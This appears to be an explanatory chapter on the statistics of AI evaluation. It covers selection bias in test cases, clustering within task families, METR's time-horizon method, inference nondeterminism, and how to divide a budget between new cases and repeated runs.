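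Choosing test cases for convenience can make a score too high or too low, depending on what made the cases easy to collect. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a score on them will not predict how well a model handles large numbers. If the team favoured faults that are easy to check, and the system is also better at repairing those, 92% is too high an estimate for similar faults that were not tested.

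Filtering out easy cases usually makes a system's score lower than its pass rate in daily use. Benchmark makers remove these cases because a case that every system passes cannot help rank the systems. Suppose half of all ordinary faults are easy, and a system repairs all of those and 84% of the rest. Its pass rate on ordinary faults is 92%, but it scores 84% on a set without the easy ones. The filtered set may still rank systems well, but its scores should not be treated as pass rates in daily use.

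Choosing cases because a current model fails them distorts the ranking too. Suppose two systems each pass 80% of a population of cases, and their failures are independent. If the team keeps only the cases that the first system failed, the first system scores 0% and the second still scores 80%, though they are equally good. Real systems tend to fail on some of the same cases, so the gap would be smaller, but the selection still puts the model used for filtering at a disadvantage. If some of that model's failures were due to chance, it will also appear to improve when it tries the same cases again.

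A filter of this kind can also miss what it was meant to remove. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) examined multiple-choice legal questions that had been filtered against guessing. A model saw only the answer options, and a question stayed in the set only if the model could not work out the answer from them. GPT-5.6, a stronger model, still recovered about half the answers without seeing the questions. The more another model's blind guesses agreed with those of the filtering model, the more the filter seemed to lower that model's score. This pattern comes from only twelve data points and is largely due to one of them, and the paper presents it as a hypothesis to test.

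Selection can also favour the models that do the filtering. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused to answer. Refusing is the safe response, so this could raise those families' scores. *JMedEthicBench* checked for such an advantage and cites as evidence against it that Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower (9.06) than Claude Opus 4.1 (9.36). This evidence is weak because both models belong to a family that took part in the filtering.

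### Why a larger set keeps the bias

If faults with easy checks make up 60% of the target population, and the system repairs 92% of them but only 70% of the others, its true pass rate is 0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 70% = 83.2%. The team's Wilson interval, 85.0% to 95.9%, would not include that rate. If the team collected 10,000 cases in the same way, it would probably get a score near 92% again, with an interval of about 91.5% to 92.5%. The score would still be almost nine points too high, but the narrower interval would make the team much more confident in it.

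Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, produced this effect with real data. They used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated every response they received from language models, so the true average rating was known. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The bias remained as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Something similar can happen when a company checks a deployed system by reviewing conversations that users complained about.

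The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much damage a slight bias can do. For a population in which a fraction f ends up in the sample,

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the values in the population and ρ is the correlation between a member's value and whether that member is in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero. Meng, in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, applied this to surveys before the 2016 US presidential election, using the case of 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, reporting whether they would vote for Trump. The correlation was only about 0.005 in size. But with f = 0.01 the square root is about 10, and σ is about 0.5 for a nearly even split, so the error is around 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people has a standard error of the same size. The 2.3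 million answers were worth about as much as 400 random ones.

The team cannot find such a bias by studying its 100 results, because they contain no information about the faults the team left out. Kawano and colleagues similarly point out that statistical corrections depend on assumptions about how cases were selected, which the scored cases alone cannot confirm.

### Drawing cases from a defined population

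The remedy is to define the population first and then sample from it at random. The team could number every fault that its programmers logged in the past year and draw 100 at random. It would have to score all 100, including any that need a human to check the repair. The interval would then describe last year's faults, and using it for next year's would assume that the two years' faults are alike.

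Kawano and colleagues recommend a *probability sample*, in which every case has a known chance of selection that is greater than zero. The chances need not be equal. If the log holds 9,000 faults in short programs and 1,000 in long ones, the team might draw 50 of each to get a decent look at the long programs. Say the system repairs 48 of the 50 short programs and 30 of the 50 long ones. The plain average is 78%, but each short case stands for 180 logged faults and each long case for 20. The estimate for the whole log is therefore

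(48 × 180 + 30 × 20) ÷ 10,000 = 92.4%.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator weights each result by one divided by the case's chance of selection. It lets benchmark makers include extra hard cases without biasing the estimate, as long as they record how much more likely those cases were to be selected. It cannot correct for the removal of every easy case, because no weighting can make up for cases that had no chance of selection.

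Random sampling also compares well with more elaborate ways of choosing a small set of questions. Some evaluators save money by testing a model on a few carefully chosen questions and predicting its full score from other models' results. Kawano and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Zhang and others, which found that none of these methods consistently beat the average score on a random subset when the new model was more accurate than the models used to make the predictions. New models are often more accurate than earlier ones, and they are usually the ones people want to test.

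There is often no list of the population, particularly when experts write the cases from scratch. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to then justify how they chose their cases and discuss how far their conclusions generalize. If the team can defend its 100 cases only as a sample of faults with easy checks, it can report 92% for those faults and make no claim about others until it has tested some.

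## Why do cases from the same family count for less?

A random sample can provide less evidence than its size suggests if the cases are drawn in groups. The standard error of 2.7 points assumed 100 independent results, but the team's cases come in families of four. After seeing the system repair three loops that stop too early, the team learns very little from a fourth.

Results agree in this way whenever cases share something that decides success. Arithmetic questions built from one template need the same calculation with different numbers. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, and a system that cannot install the software in a code repository will probably fail every task drawn from that repository. A shared solution method is harder to spot, because the same trick can solve two puzzles that look unrelated.

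### The design effect

The *within-family correlation*, ρ, measures how strongly results in a family agree. It is 0 when one result gives no information about another in the same family, and 1 when the cases in a family all pass or all fail together. If the overall failure rate is q and one case in a family fails, the chance that another case in that family fails is q + ρ(1 − q). For the team, with q = 8% and an assumed ρ of 0.6, that chance is 63%.

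This agreement makes the score less certain. A single result has variance p(1 − p), and two results from the same family have covariance ρp(1 − p). A family of m cases contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so its number of passes has variance

mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p) = mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the *design effect*. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the *effective number of cases*, which is how many independent cases would carry the same information. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. With families of four and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, so the team's 100 cases carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 2.7 to 4.5 points.

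| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 2.7 points |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 63 | 3.4 points |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 36 | 4.5 points |
| 1 | 4.0 | 25 | 5.4 points |

With 36 cases in Wilson's formula instead of 100, the team's interval widens from 85%–96% to roughly 79%–97%.

If the system passed every case, the team could not estimate ρ from the results. The cautious choice would be to assume that ρ = 1 and count 25 families instead of 100 cases, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 2.95% to 11.3%.

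### Clustered standard errors

The team does not have to guess ρ if it has some failures to look at. Miller recommends the *clustered standard error*, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is the result of case i in family c, and s̄ is the overall average. The sums run over every pair of cases within a family. A pair adds to the total if both results are on the same side of the average, and subtracts from it if they are on opposite sides.

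The same 92% can therefore have quite different standard errors, depending on where the eight failures fall:

| Families containing the eight failures | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|
| Two families, with four failures each | 5.4 points |
| Three families, with four, two and two | 4.6 points |
| Eight families, with one each | 2.3 points |

The last figure is below the ordinary 2.7 because the failures happen to be spread more evenly than independent failures usually are. This shouldn't reassure the team much, because an estimate based on eight failures in 25 families is rough, and moving two or three failures can change it by a point.

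Miller measured the effect on real tests of Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages.

| Test | Questions | Families | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

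Squaring the ratio gives the design effect. DROP's 9,622 questions are worth about 1,000 independent ones, while RACE-H's 3,498 are worth about 2,900, so the smaller test carries more information. This is partly because DROP has more questions per passage (about 16, against three) and partly because results within a passage are more strongly correlated on DROP. If every passage had the same number of questions, the ratios would imply a ρ of about 0.5 for DROP and 0.1 for RACE-H. A shared passage does not always matter much, so evaluators have to measure its effect. Miller concludes that the published confidence intervals for the Llama 3 models on reading tests are probably too narrow.

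Comparisons between systems need the same correction. Suppose systems A and B disagree on nine of the team's cases, and A passes eight of them. If the nine cases were independent, this would be good evidence for A, because a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. But if the eight cases are two whole families, A did better on two families and B on part of a third, which could easily be luck.

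### Everything else that could have been different

The team could have chosen a different kind of fault, but it could also have worded the instructions differently or used another scorer. *Generalizability theory* handles all such conditions together, treating each as a *facet* with its own variance. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed the theory for educational tests, and Robert Brennan set it out in a 2001 textbook. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter that applies the theory to AI, treats a test as a sample from a universe of questions, judges and occasions that the evaluator might have used.

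For a single system, and leaving aside interactions between facets, the variance of the team's score is

σ²_family/25 + σ²_case/100 + σ²_wording/1 + σ²_scorer/1.

The team divides each variance by the number of examples it sampled: 25 families, 100 cases, one wording and one scorer. The correlation ρ is the family facet's share of the variance between results, so with ρ = 0.6, families account for 0.044 of the total p(1 − p) = 0.074. The other 0.029 comes from differences between cases in the same family and, because the team ran each case once, from chance differences between runs.

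Which of these terms the team should count depends on what it wants to conclude. If only these 25 kinds of fault will come up, in new programs, then the families are fixed and the first term drops out. The 92% is then a fairly precise estimate, with a standard error of √(0.029/100), or 1.7 points. If new kinds of fault will come up, the first term counts and the 92% is a rough estimate, with a standard error of 4.5 points.

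The wording term is more troublesome, because the team used only one wording and its 100 results can't show how much another would have changed the score. Suppose the choice of wording typically moves the score by three points. The full standard error is then √(4.5² + 3²) ≈ 5.4 points. With five wordings, the team could measure the effect and would reduce the standard error to about 4.7. Adding cases would not reduce the wording term. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about human judges, that adding questions does not help when the problem is disagreement between judges. A conclusion can cover only the facets that the evaluator has sampled, so the team has no basis for including other wordings or scorers in its margin of error.

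Real tests also contain families of cases that nobody has labelled. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed results from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They tried six accounts of the abilities behind the scores, and under every one, results on some questions were still more closely correlated than those abilities could explain. The models came in families too, since many were modified copies of a few base models. Treating them all as independent would exaggerate the precision of any pattern found across them.

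Hardy and colleagues also estimated how much each facet of the leaderboard contributed to differences in scores. The submitter's identity accounted for about 9% of the variance, more than the model's architecture or the way it was adapted for use. They warn against reading this as the effect of particular people, because the category also reflects things like missing documentation and unrecorded differences in training.

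### Ten new families or 250 more cases

Suppose the team could add either ten cases to each of its 25 families (250 new cases) or ten new families of four cases each (40 new cases). With ρ = 0.6, the 250 cases would reduce the standard error for faults in general from 4.5 to 4.3 points, while the 40 cases would reduce it to 3.8.

Adding more programs reduces the standard error so little because the family variance is still divided by 25. Even a million more programs with the same kinds of fault would leave a standard error of 4.2 points, since the result would still depend on which 25 kinds the team picked. If the team had started with 100 kinds of fault and one program for each, the standard error would have been 2.7 points for the same number of cases.

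Having several cases per family still helps the team find out which kinds of fault the system handles badly and estimate ρ. Adding families helps only if they really are new. For example, a system that can repair loops that stop too early can probably also repair loops that run one step too long. If the team counts these as two independent families, the clustered standard error will be too small.

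### Leaving out whole families

The division into families also matters while a team is developing its system. Suppose the team uses two programs from each family to improve its instructions and saves the other two for the final test. It notices that the system often fails on loops, so it adds a reminder to check the last step of every loop. The score on the saved programs then goes up. The improvement is real, but the final test includes the same kind of fault that the reminder addresses, so the higher score shows only that the system can repair new programs with familiar faults.

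To support a claim about new kinds of fault, the team has to leave whole families out of development. It might develop on 20 families and keep five unseen. With only five unseen families of four cases each and ρ = 0.6, the standard error is about 10 points. The team can get more from the same data by repeating the process, leaving out a different five families each time until every family has been left out once. But it must restart development in each round, without using what it learned from the families it is about to test. This is easy when software does the development, but a person who has already thought of the reminder about loops will still remember it in later rounds.

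### METR's time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit, makes unusually explicit use of task families in one of the most widely followed measures of AI progress, the *50% time horizon*. This is the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR expects an AI system to succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

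*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 79 families among the 228 tasks in version 1.1 of the suite. A March note by METR (2026) describes a family as one to 20 somewhat similar tasks. One family is about symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that fits some data.

METR gives each task a weight of 1/√m, where m is the size of its family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four single tasks. It would count as much as 16 if all tasks had equal weight, and as much as one if all families did. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, equal task weights are for questions about a randomly chosen task, equal family weights are for questions about a randomly chosen family, and METR's rule is a compromise between them. METR's rule agrees with the design effect only when ρ = 1/(√m + 1), which is 0.2 for a family of 16. If ρ were 0.6, those 16 tasks would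 carry only as much information as 1.6 independent ones. The choice of weights hardly matters here in practice, since METR found that dropping them changed its time horizons by less than 10%.

The families have more influence on the confidence intervals, which METR computes with a *hierarchical bootstrap*. It draws families at random from the existing ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way. It recalculates the time horizon from each sample, and the spread over many repetitions gives the interval. If METR drew only tasks and attempts, every sample would contain the same families, and the interval would leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of families.

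The resulting intervals are wide, often a factor of two in each direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice of statistical method. When it left out the 34 public tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to just over seven hours, and almost all of that drop came from five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

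METR also leaves out whole families when it compares statistical models. It fits each model without one family, predicts the AI system's results on that family, and repeats this for all the others. Leaving out single tasks would make the predictions look too good, because the model would already have been fitted to results on similar tasks. Nguyen and Fithian did much the same with their own two models, leaving out about a fifth of the families at a time. Both models predicted better than the existing method on all twelve measures. But when Nguyen and Fithian treated the 79 families as the independent units, most of the intervals for the improvement on individual AI systems included zero. These checks test a statistical model's predictions and do not show whether an AI developer had trained its system on similar tasks.

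The suite's coverage is weakest for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) expanded it in January, the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of the 31 had measured human times. None takes more than 30 hours. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on what the model can do. It said it would need more hard tasks to do so.

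Measuring higher reliability would take many more tasks at every length. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would need about 300 "highly diverse" tasks in each range of lengths, which is close to the 299 straight passes needed to show a failure rate below 1%. The diversity matters as much as the number, because 300 similar tasks might not include the kind that the system would fail in real use.

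METR's intervals also leave out uncertainty in the human time for each task, which often comes from a few people or from an estimate. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the intervals grew by 14%.

METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, describes capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one new kind of task, METR asked models to design evaluations for its researchers, who judged none of the designs useful.

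## What does running the same case again add?

So far the team has run each case once. If it ran the set again with the same configuration, some of the 92 passes would probably become failures, and some of the eight failures would become passes. Running each case several times averages out these changes. This takes much less work than writing new cases, so it is a tempting way to make a score more precise. How much it helps depends on whether the team wants to measure performance on these 100 cases, predict performance on new ones, or compare two systems.

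### Why a case can pass and then fail

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones to a degree set by the *temperature*. Each chosen token influences the ones after it, so one different word can lead two runs to different solutions. Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, and found that they typically diverged within the first 1% of their text.

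Runs of the same case can differ even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. In one example, two such runs of the model Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. In the second, it looked through a whole folder and repaired the program.

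The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the order changes between runs because a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. The answer to a request can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that they can change which token ranks first when the top two are nearly tied.

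Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. When the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of the new software took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

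Batching matters at higher temperatures too. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities and found that batching shifted them noticeably when they lay between 0.1 and 0.9. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, is therefore not enough to make a run repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed controls only the sampling, so variation from the arithmetic has to be fixed separately.

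Setting the temperature to zero may not make scores steadier. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models ten times each with two agent programs, and scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the usual setting in all six combinations. Qwen3-32B's score at temperature zero ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% with one program. Changing the temperature can also change the ability that the test measures. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for software repair, averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

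When a system works on a computer over many steps, its results also depend on that computer. When Anthropic removed the limits on computing resources in its Terminal-Bench experiment, the share of attempts that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. On SWE-bench, giving the system five times as much memory raised its score by 1.54 points. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because model services slow down under heavy traffic, but it has not measured this effect.

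The outside software that a task relies on can also change after the task is built. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports fixes to 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, some of which had problems because of such changes. Terminal-Bench reports fewer timeouts and errors since version 4.0, for which its maintainers used Anthropic's method to set time and memory limits.

### How much results change

On tests with many short questions, chance changes the total score very little. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on six Arabic-centred language models, describes running each model three times on each test with only the random seed changed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The largest standard deviation was 4.2 points, on a test with only 100 questions. On several of the larger tests, the average standard deviation was 0.2 points or less.

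A system's total score can stay the same between runs even when many individual results change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents operate parts of software interfaces, GPT-5 mini attempted 278 tasks twice and scored 52.5% both times. But 48 of the tasks (17.3%) had a different result the second time. Of these, 24 went from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass.

Other agent tests show similar instability:

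- *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of GLM-5.1, a model chosen because it was good enough to complete many tasks but not reliably. Of 32 programming scenarios, it passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on 16.
- Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, sorted results on 108 long professional tasks into pass, partial and fail. For the five configurations they tested, between 18% and 46% of tasks did not stay in one category over five runs.
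- In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. A Doubao model scored 0.10 on the same task all three times. A tester who saw only the Qwen model's bad run could not have told the two apart.

### What more runs can and cannot reduce

Each case has a true pass rate, pᵢ, which is the share of runs the system would pass if it attempted that case endlessly. The *between-case variance* is the variance of these rates from one case to another. The *within-case variance* is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures how much results vary when the system repeats the same case. For N independent cases with R runs each,

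Var(score) = (between-case variance + within-case variance/R) / N.

Running the same cases again reduces only the within-case part of the average score's variance, while adding cases reduces both parts. The team's between-case and within-case variances must add up to its total of about 0.074. We will assume that the between-case variance is 0.055, the within-case variance is 0.019, and the cases are independent.

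| Cases | Runs per case | Standard error for similar cases | Standard error for these cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 5 | 2.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 100 | endless | 2.3 points | 0 |
| 200 | 1 | 1.9 points | 1.0 point |

If the team wants to know how the system would do on similar cases, running 200 cases once is better than running 100 cases any number of times. Repetition is even less useful here because the team's cases come in families of four. With a within-family correlation of 0.6, endless runs would reduce the standard error only from 4.5 to 4.3 points.

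The last column is for benchmark accuracy, so it leaves out the between-case variance and does not show how precise the estimate is for similar cases. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical variation they observed, showing a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs per system, and a one-point improvement about 36. Their calculation uses only the variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, so 36 runs could establish that one system is better on those tasks without establishing that it is better on others. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs of each configuration on a single task. These runs show in detail how results on that task vary, but they cannot show how much results vary between tasks.

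The team cannot estimate its own two variances from one run per case. Its eight failures might be cases that the system never passes, and then repetition would add nothing. Or the system might have a 92% chance of passing each case, and then rerunning an old case would be as informative as running a new one.

A second run of the set can distinguish these possibilities. A case with pass rate p gives different results in two runs with probability 2p(1 − p), so the within-case variance is half the share of cases whose results change. If that variance is 0.019, about four of the team's 100 cases should change. In *ComponentBench*, 17.3% of GPT-5 mini's results changed between two runs, so the within-case variance is about 0.087, out of a total variance of 0.249. Unlimited runs would therefore narrow the interval for similar tasks by only about 19%.

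### A measurement with 16 models

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, estimated both variances for 16 models from five providers. In March 2026 they took the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and later dropped one because some requests for it had returned no response. Each model attempted the other 99 problems five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one. They used LeetCode's own tests to grade all 15,840 attempts.

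With one prompt, each model has 495 results, but they are not independent, because five runs of one problem are related like a family of five cases. For GPT-4.1, pooling the results in the usual formula as if they were independent gave an interval 8.6 points wide. The right width was 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 for the fixed set of 99. Across the models, pooled intervals were typically about half as wide as they should be for new problems and twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set. In simulations based on three of the models, pooled 95% intervals contained the true pass rate for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. Resampling whole problems, and then runs within them, raised this to about 95%.

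Zhou and colleagues also worked out how much repetition could ever achieve. Compared with one run per problem, endless runs can reduce the variance by at most a factor of

1 + within-case variance/between-case variance.

The median of this factor was 1.34, so endless repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model. Across models, the narrowing ranged from 2% to 23%. These medians and ranges leave out two models whose settings were inconsistent or could not be controlled. Repetition would help so little because results were consistent from run to run. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. The choice of prompt made little difference to the factor.

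With the correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking could not be separated with 95% confidence, and those included the top three models. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% and GPT-4.1-mini 59.0%, but 99 problems are far too few to confirm a gap that small.

These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, although a few models did not support all the settings. Zhou and colleagues expect repetition to help more at higher temperatures, or on sets with more problems that a model passes about half the time. They tested only programs written in a single reply. Agents may vary more, since 16 of the 32 scenarios in *AgentLens* had mixed results. The problems were the newest available, not a random sample from a defined population. The 14% therefore can't be assumed to apply to other tests, but anyone with two or more runs per case can calculate the equivalent figure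 for their own test.

### Comparing two systems on the same cases

Rerunning the same cases is much more useful for comparing two systems than for scoring one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates "data noise", which comes from the choice of cases, from "prediction noise", which comes from rerunning them. Across many tests and pairs of models, Wang finds that prediction noise is usually larger when both models attempt the same cases. Zhou and colleagues found that data noise is larger for individual scores. Both findings can hold because comparing models on the same cases removes most of the effect of the cases' difficulty.

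Suppose one student scores 60% on last year's exam and another scores 50% on this year's. The gap may only mean that last year's questions were easier. Giving both students the same exam would rule that out. A *paired comparison* of systems A and B uses the same cases for both and takes the difference on each case: 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 if both pass or both fail. The next step is to calculate the standard error of the average difference.

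In the earlier example, A passed 92 of the team's cases, B passed 89, and their results differed on nine. The paired standard error of A's three-point lead is 3.0 points. It would have been 4.1 points if the team had tested A and B on separate sets of 100 cases.

Both systems in that example gave the same results every time, so the 3.0 points came entirely from the choice of cases. For systems whose results vary between runs, the variance of the difference is

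Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when both systems tend to pass and fail the same cases. It can cancel shared difficulty but not chance differences between runs, because those are independent for A and B.

Suppose A and B each have the variances assumed for the team's system, 0.055 between cases and 0.019 within them, and their true pass rates have a correlation of 0.9 across cases. On separate case sets, the between-case variances add up to 0.110. On the same cases, only a tenth of that remains, or 0.011. The within-case variances add up to 0.038 either way. Rerun noise is therefore about a third of the between-case variance on separate case sets, but more than three times the between-case variance on the same cases.

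| What the team estimates from 100 cases | Standard error, one run | Standard error, endless runs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system's score | 2.7 points | 2.3 points | 14% |
| Difference between systems, separate cases | 3.8 points | 3.3 points | 14% |
| Difference between systems, same cases | 2.2 points | 1.0 point | 53% |

The same two systems, with the same run-to-run variation, therefore give a result like that of Zhou and colleagues in the first row and one like Wang's in the last. Wang used MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and had models answer each problem about 1,000 times. Wang found that the standard error from reruns was about twice the standard error from the choice of problems, compared with 1.9 times in this invented example.

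Wang illustrates the combined effect of pairing and averaging with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical pairs of models that pass about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

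The last column is the lead that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good. Pairing or averaging alone reduces it by about a third. Using both reduces it by two thirds or more, because pairing removes most of the case noise and averaging removes the rerun noise that pairing leaves.

In another of Wang's examples, two versions of a model in training attempted the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With one run per task, the paired difference between them was 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real difference. Averaging each version's results over five successive stages of training raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce.

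Even for unpaired comparisons, averaging reruns helps more in Wang's table than it would in Zhou and colleagues' data. Temperature is a likely reason. Wang finds that rerun noise tends to dominate paired comparisons at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, well above the 0.3 that Zhou and colleagues used. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but case noise was the larger part at 0.2 and rerun noise at 0.8.

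Wang's finding also depends on the models being alike. In the example with A and B, case noise would again be the larger part if the correlation fell below about 0.65. Wang suggests that current language models find the same questions hard because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. Pairing might help much less in a comparison between a language model and a very different kind of program.

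Pairing does not guarantee a clear winner. The ranking comparisons by Zhou and colleagues were already paired and used five runs per problem, yet 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs remained unresolved. A clear winner may also be only slightly better. Wang points out that with enough runs, the difference between a model that passes each question 61% of the time and one that passes each question 60% of the time will be statistically significant, but this does not show whether one point matters. Wang's calculations also leave out the correlation within task families, and including it would make many of the standard errors larger.

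People who read rankings often have only the published scores, so they cannot compare two models case by case. Wang's rule of thumb for them is that when two models attempt the same cases once each, the standard error of the difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. For a score of 92% on 100 cases, that is 2.7 points, so a lead of less than about five points is weak evidence that one system is better.

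### Dividing a budget between cases and runs

If new cases cost nothing, the team should run each case once and spend its whole budget on more cases. But a new case needs someone to write it, check it and build its scoring rule. Let c be the cost of a new case and g the cost of one run. A budget B then pays for N = B/(c + Rg) cases. Substituting this N into the variance formula shows that the team should minimise

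(between-case variance + within-case variance/R) × (c + Rg).

The best number of runs, as Zhou and colleagues show, is

R* = √[(within-case variance × c) / (between-case variance × g)].

Suppose a case costs $100 to write, a run costs $1, and the team has $10,000 to build and run a new set. If the variance is 0.019 between runs of the same case and 0.055 between cases, the best number of runs per case, R*, is 5.9.

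| Runs per case | Cases the budget covers | Standard error for similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 2.7 points |
| 3 | 97 | 2.5 points |
| 6 | 94 | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 83 | 2.6 points |
| 50 | 66 | 2.9 points |

Anything from three to 20 runs gives nearly the same precision. Fifty runs would be worse than one, because the extra money could have paid for 33 more cases. Fewer runs are worthwhile when each one is expensive, as it can be for agents that work for hours. At $10 a run, the formula gives 1.9 runs, and a second run is worthwhile only if a new case costs about six times as much as a run.

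Comparing two systems calls for more repetition than scoring one. With the paired variances above and the same prices, the best plan is about 13 runs per system on 79 cases. The standard error of the difference would be 1.3 points, compared with 2.2 points for one run per system on 98 cases. So the team should decide whether it wants a score or a comparison before it divides its budget.

Choosing the number of runs also requires some idea of the variances. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per case, then spending the remaining money on new cases. In their data, the median ratio of within-case to between-case variance was 0.34. Pilots on half the problems estimated this ratio only roughly, typically differing from the ratio measured on the other half by 0.18 to 0.27. For the team's new set, an error of that size would change the recommended number of runs from six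 to between three and eight, which would hardly affect the standard error.

All these formulas assume the runs of a case are independent. Five runs in the same hour may share a busy server or the same faulty download, and averaging them does not remove an error they have in common. Zhou and colleagues sent all five runs of each problem in one batch of requests, so their data cannot show how much scores drift from day to day. Anthropic recommends running coding tests at different times of day and on different days. If the team can run each case five times, it should spread the runs over a week.

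## Can the system do the task once, or every time?

Repeated runs also show whether a system with a mean pass rate of 92% fails at random or fails the same eight cases every time, which the mean alone can't show. If the failures are random, a repair that fails will probably succeed on a second attempt. If the same cases always fail, a second attempt is useless, but the team can find out which faults to give to a person.

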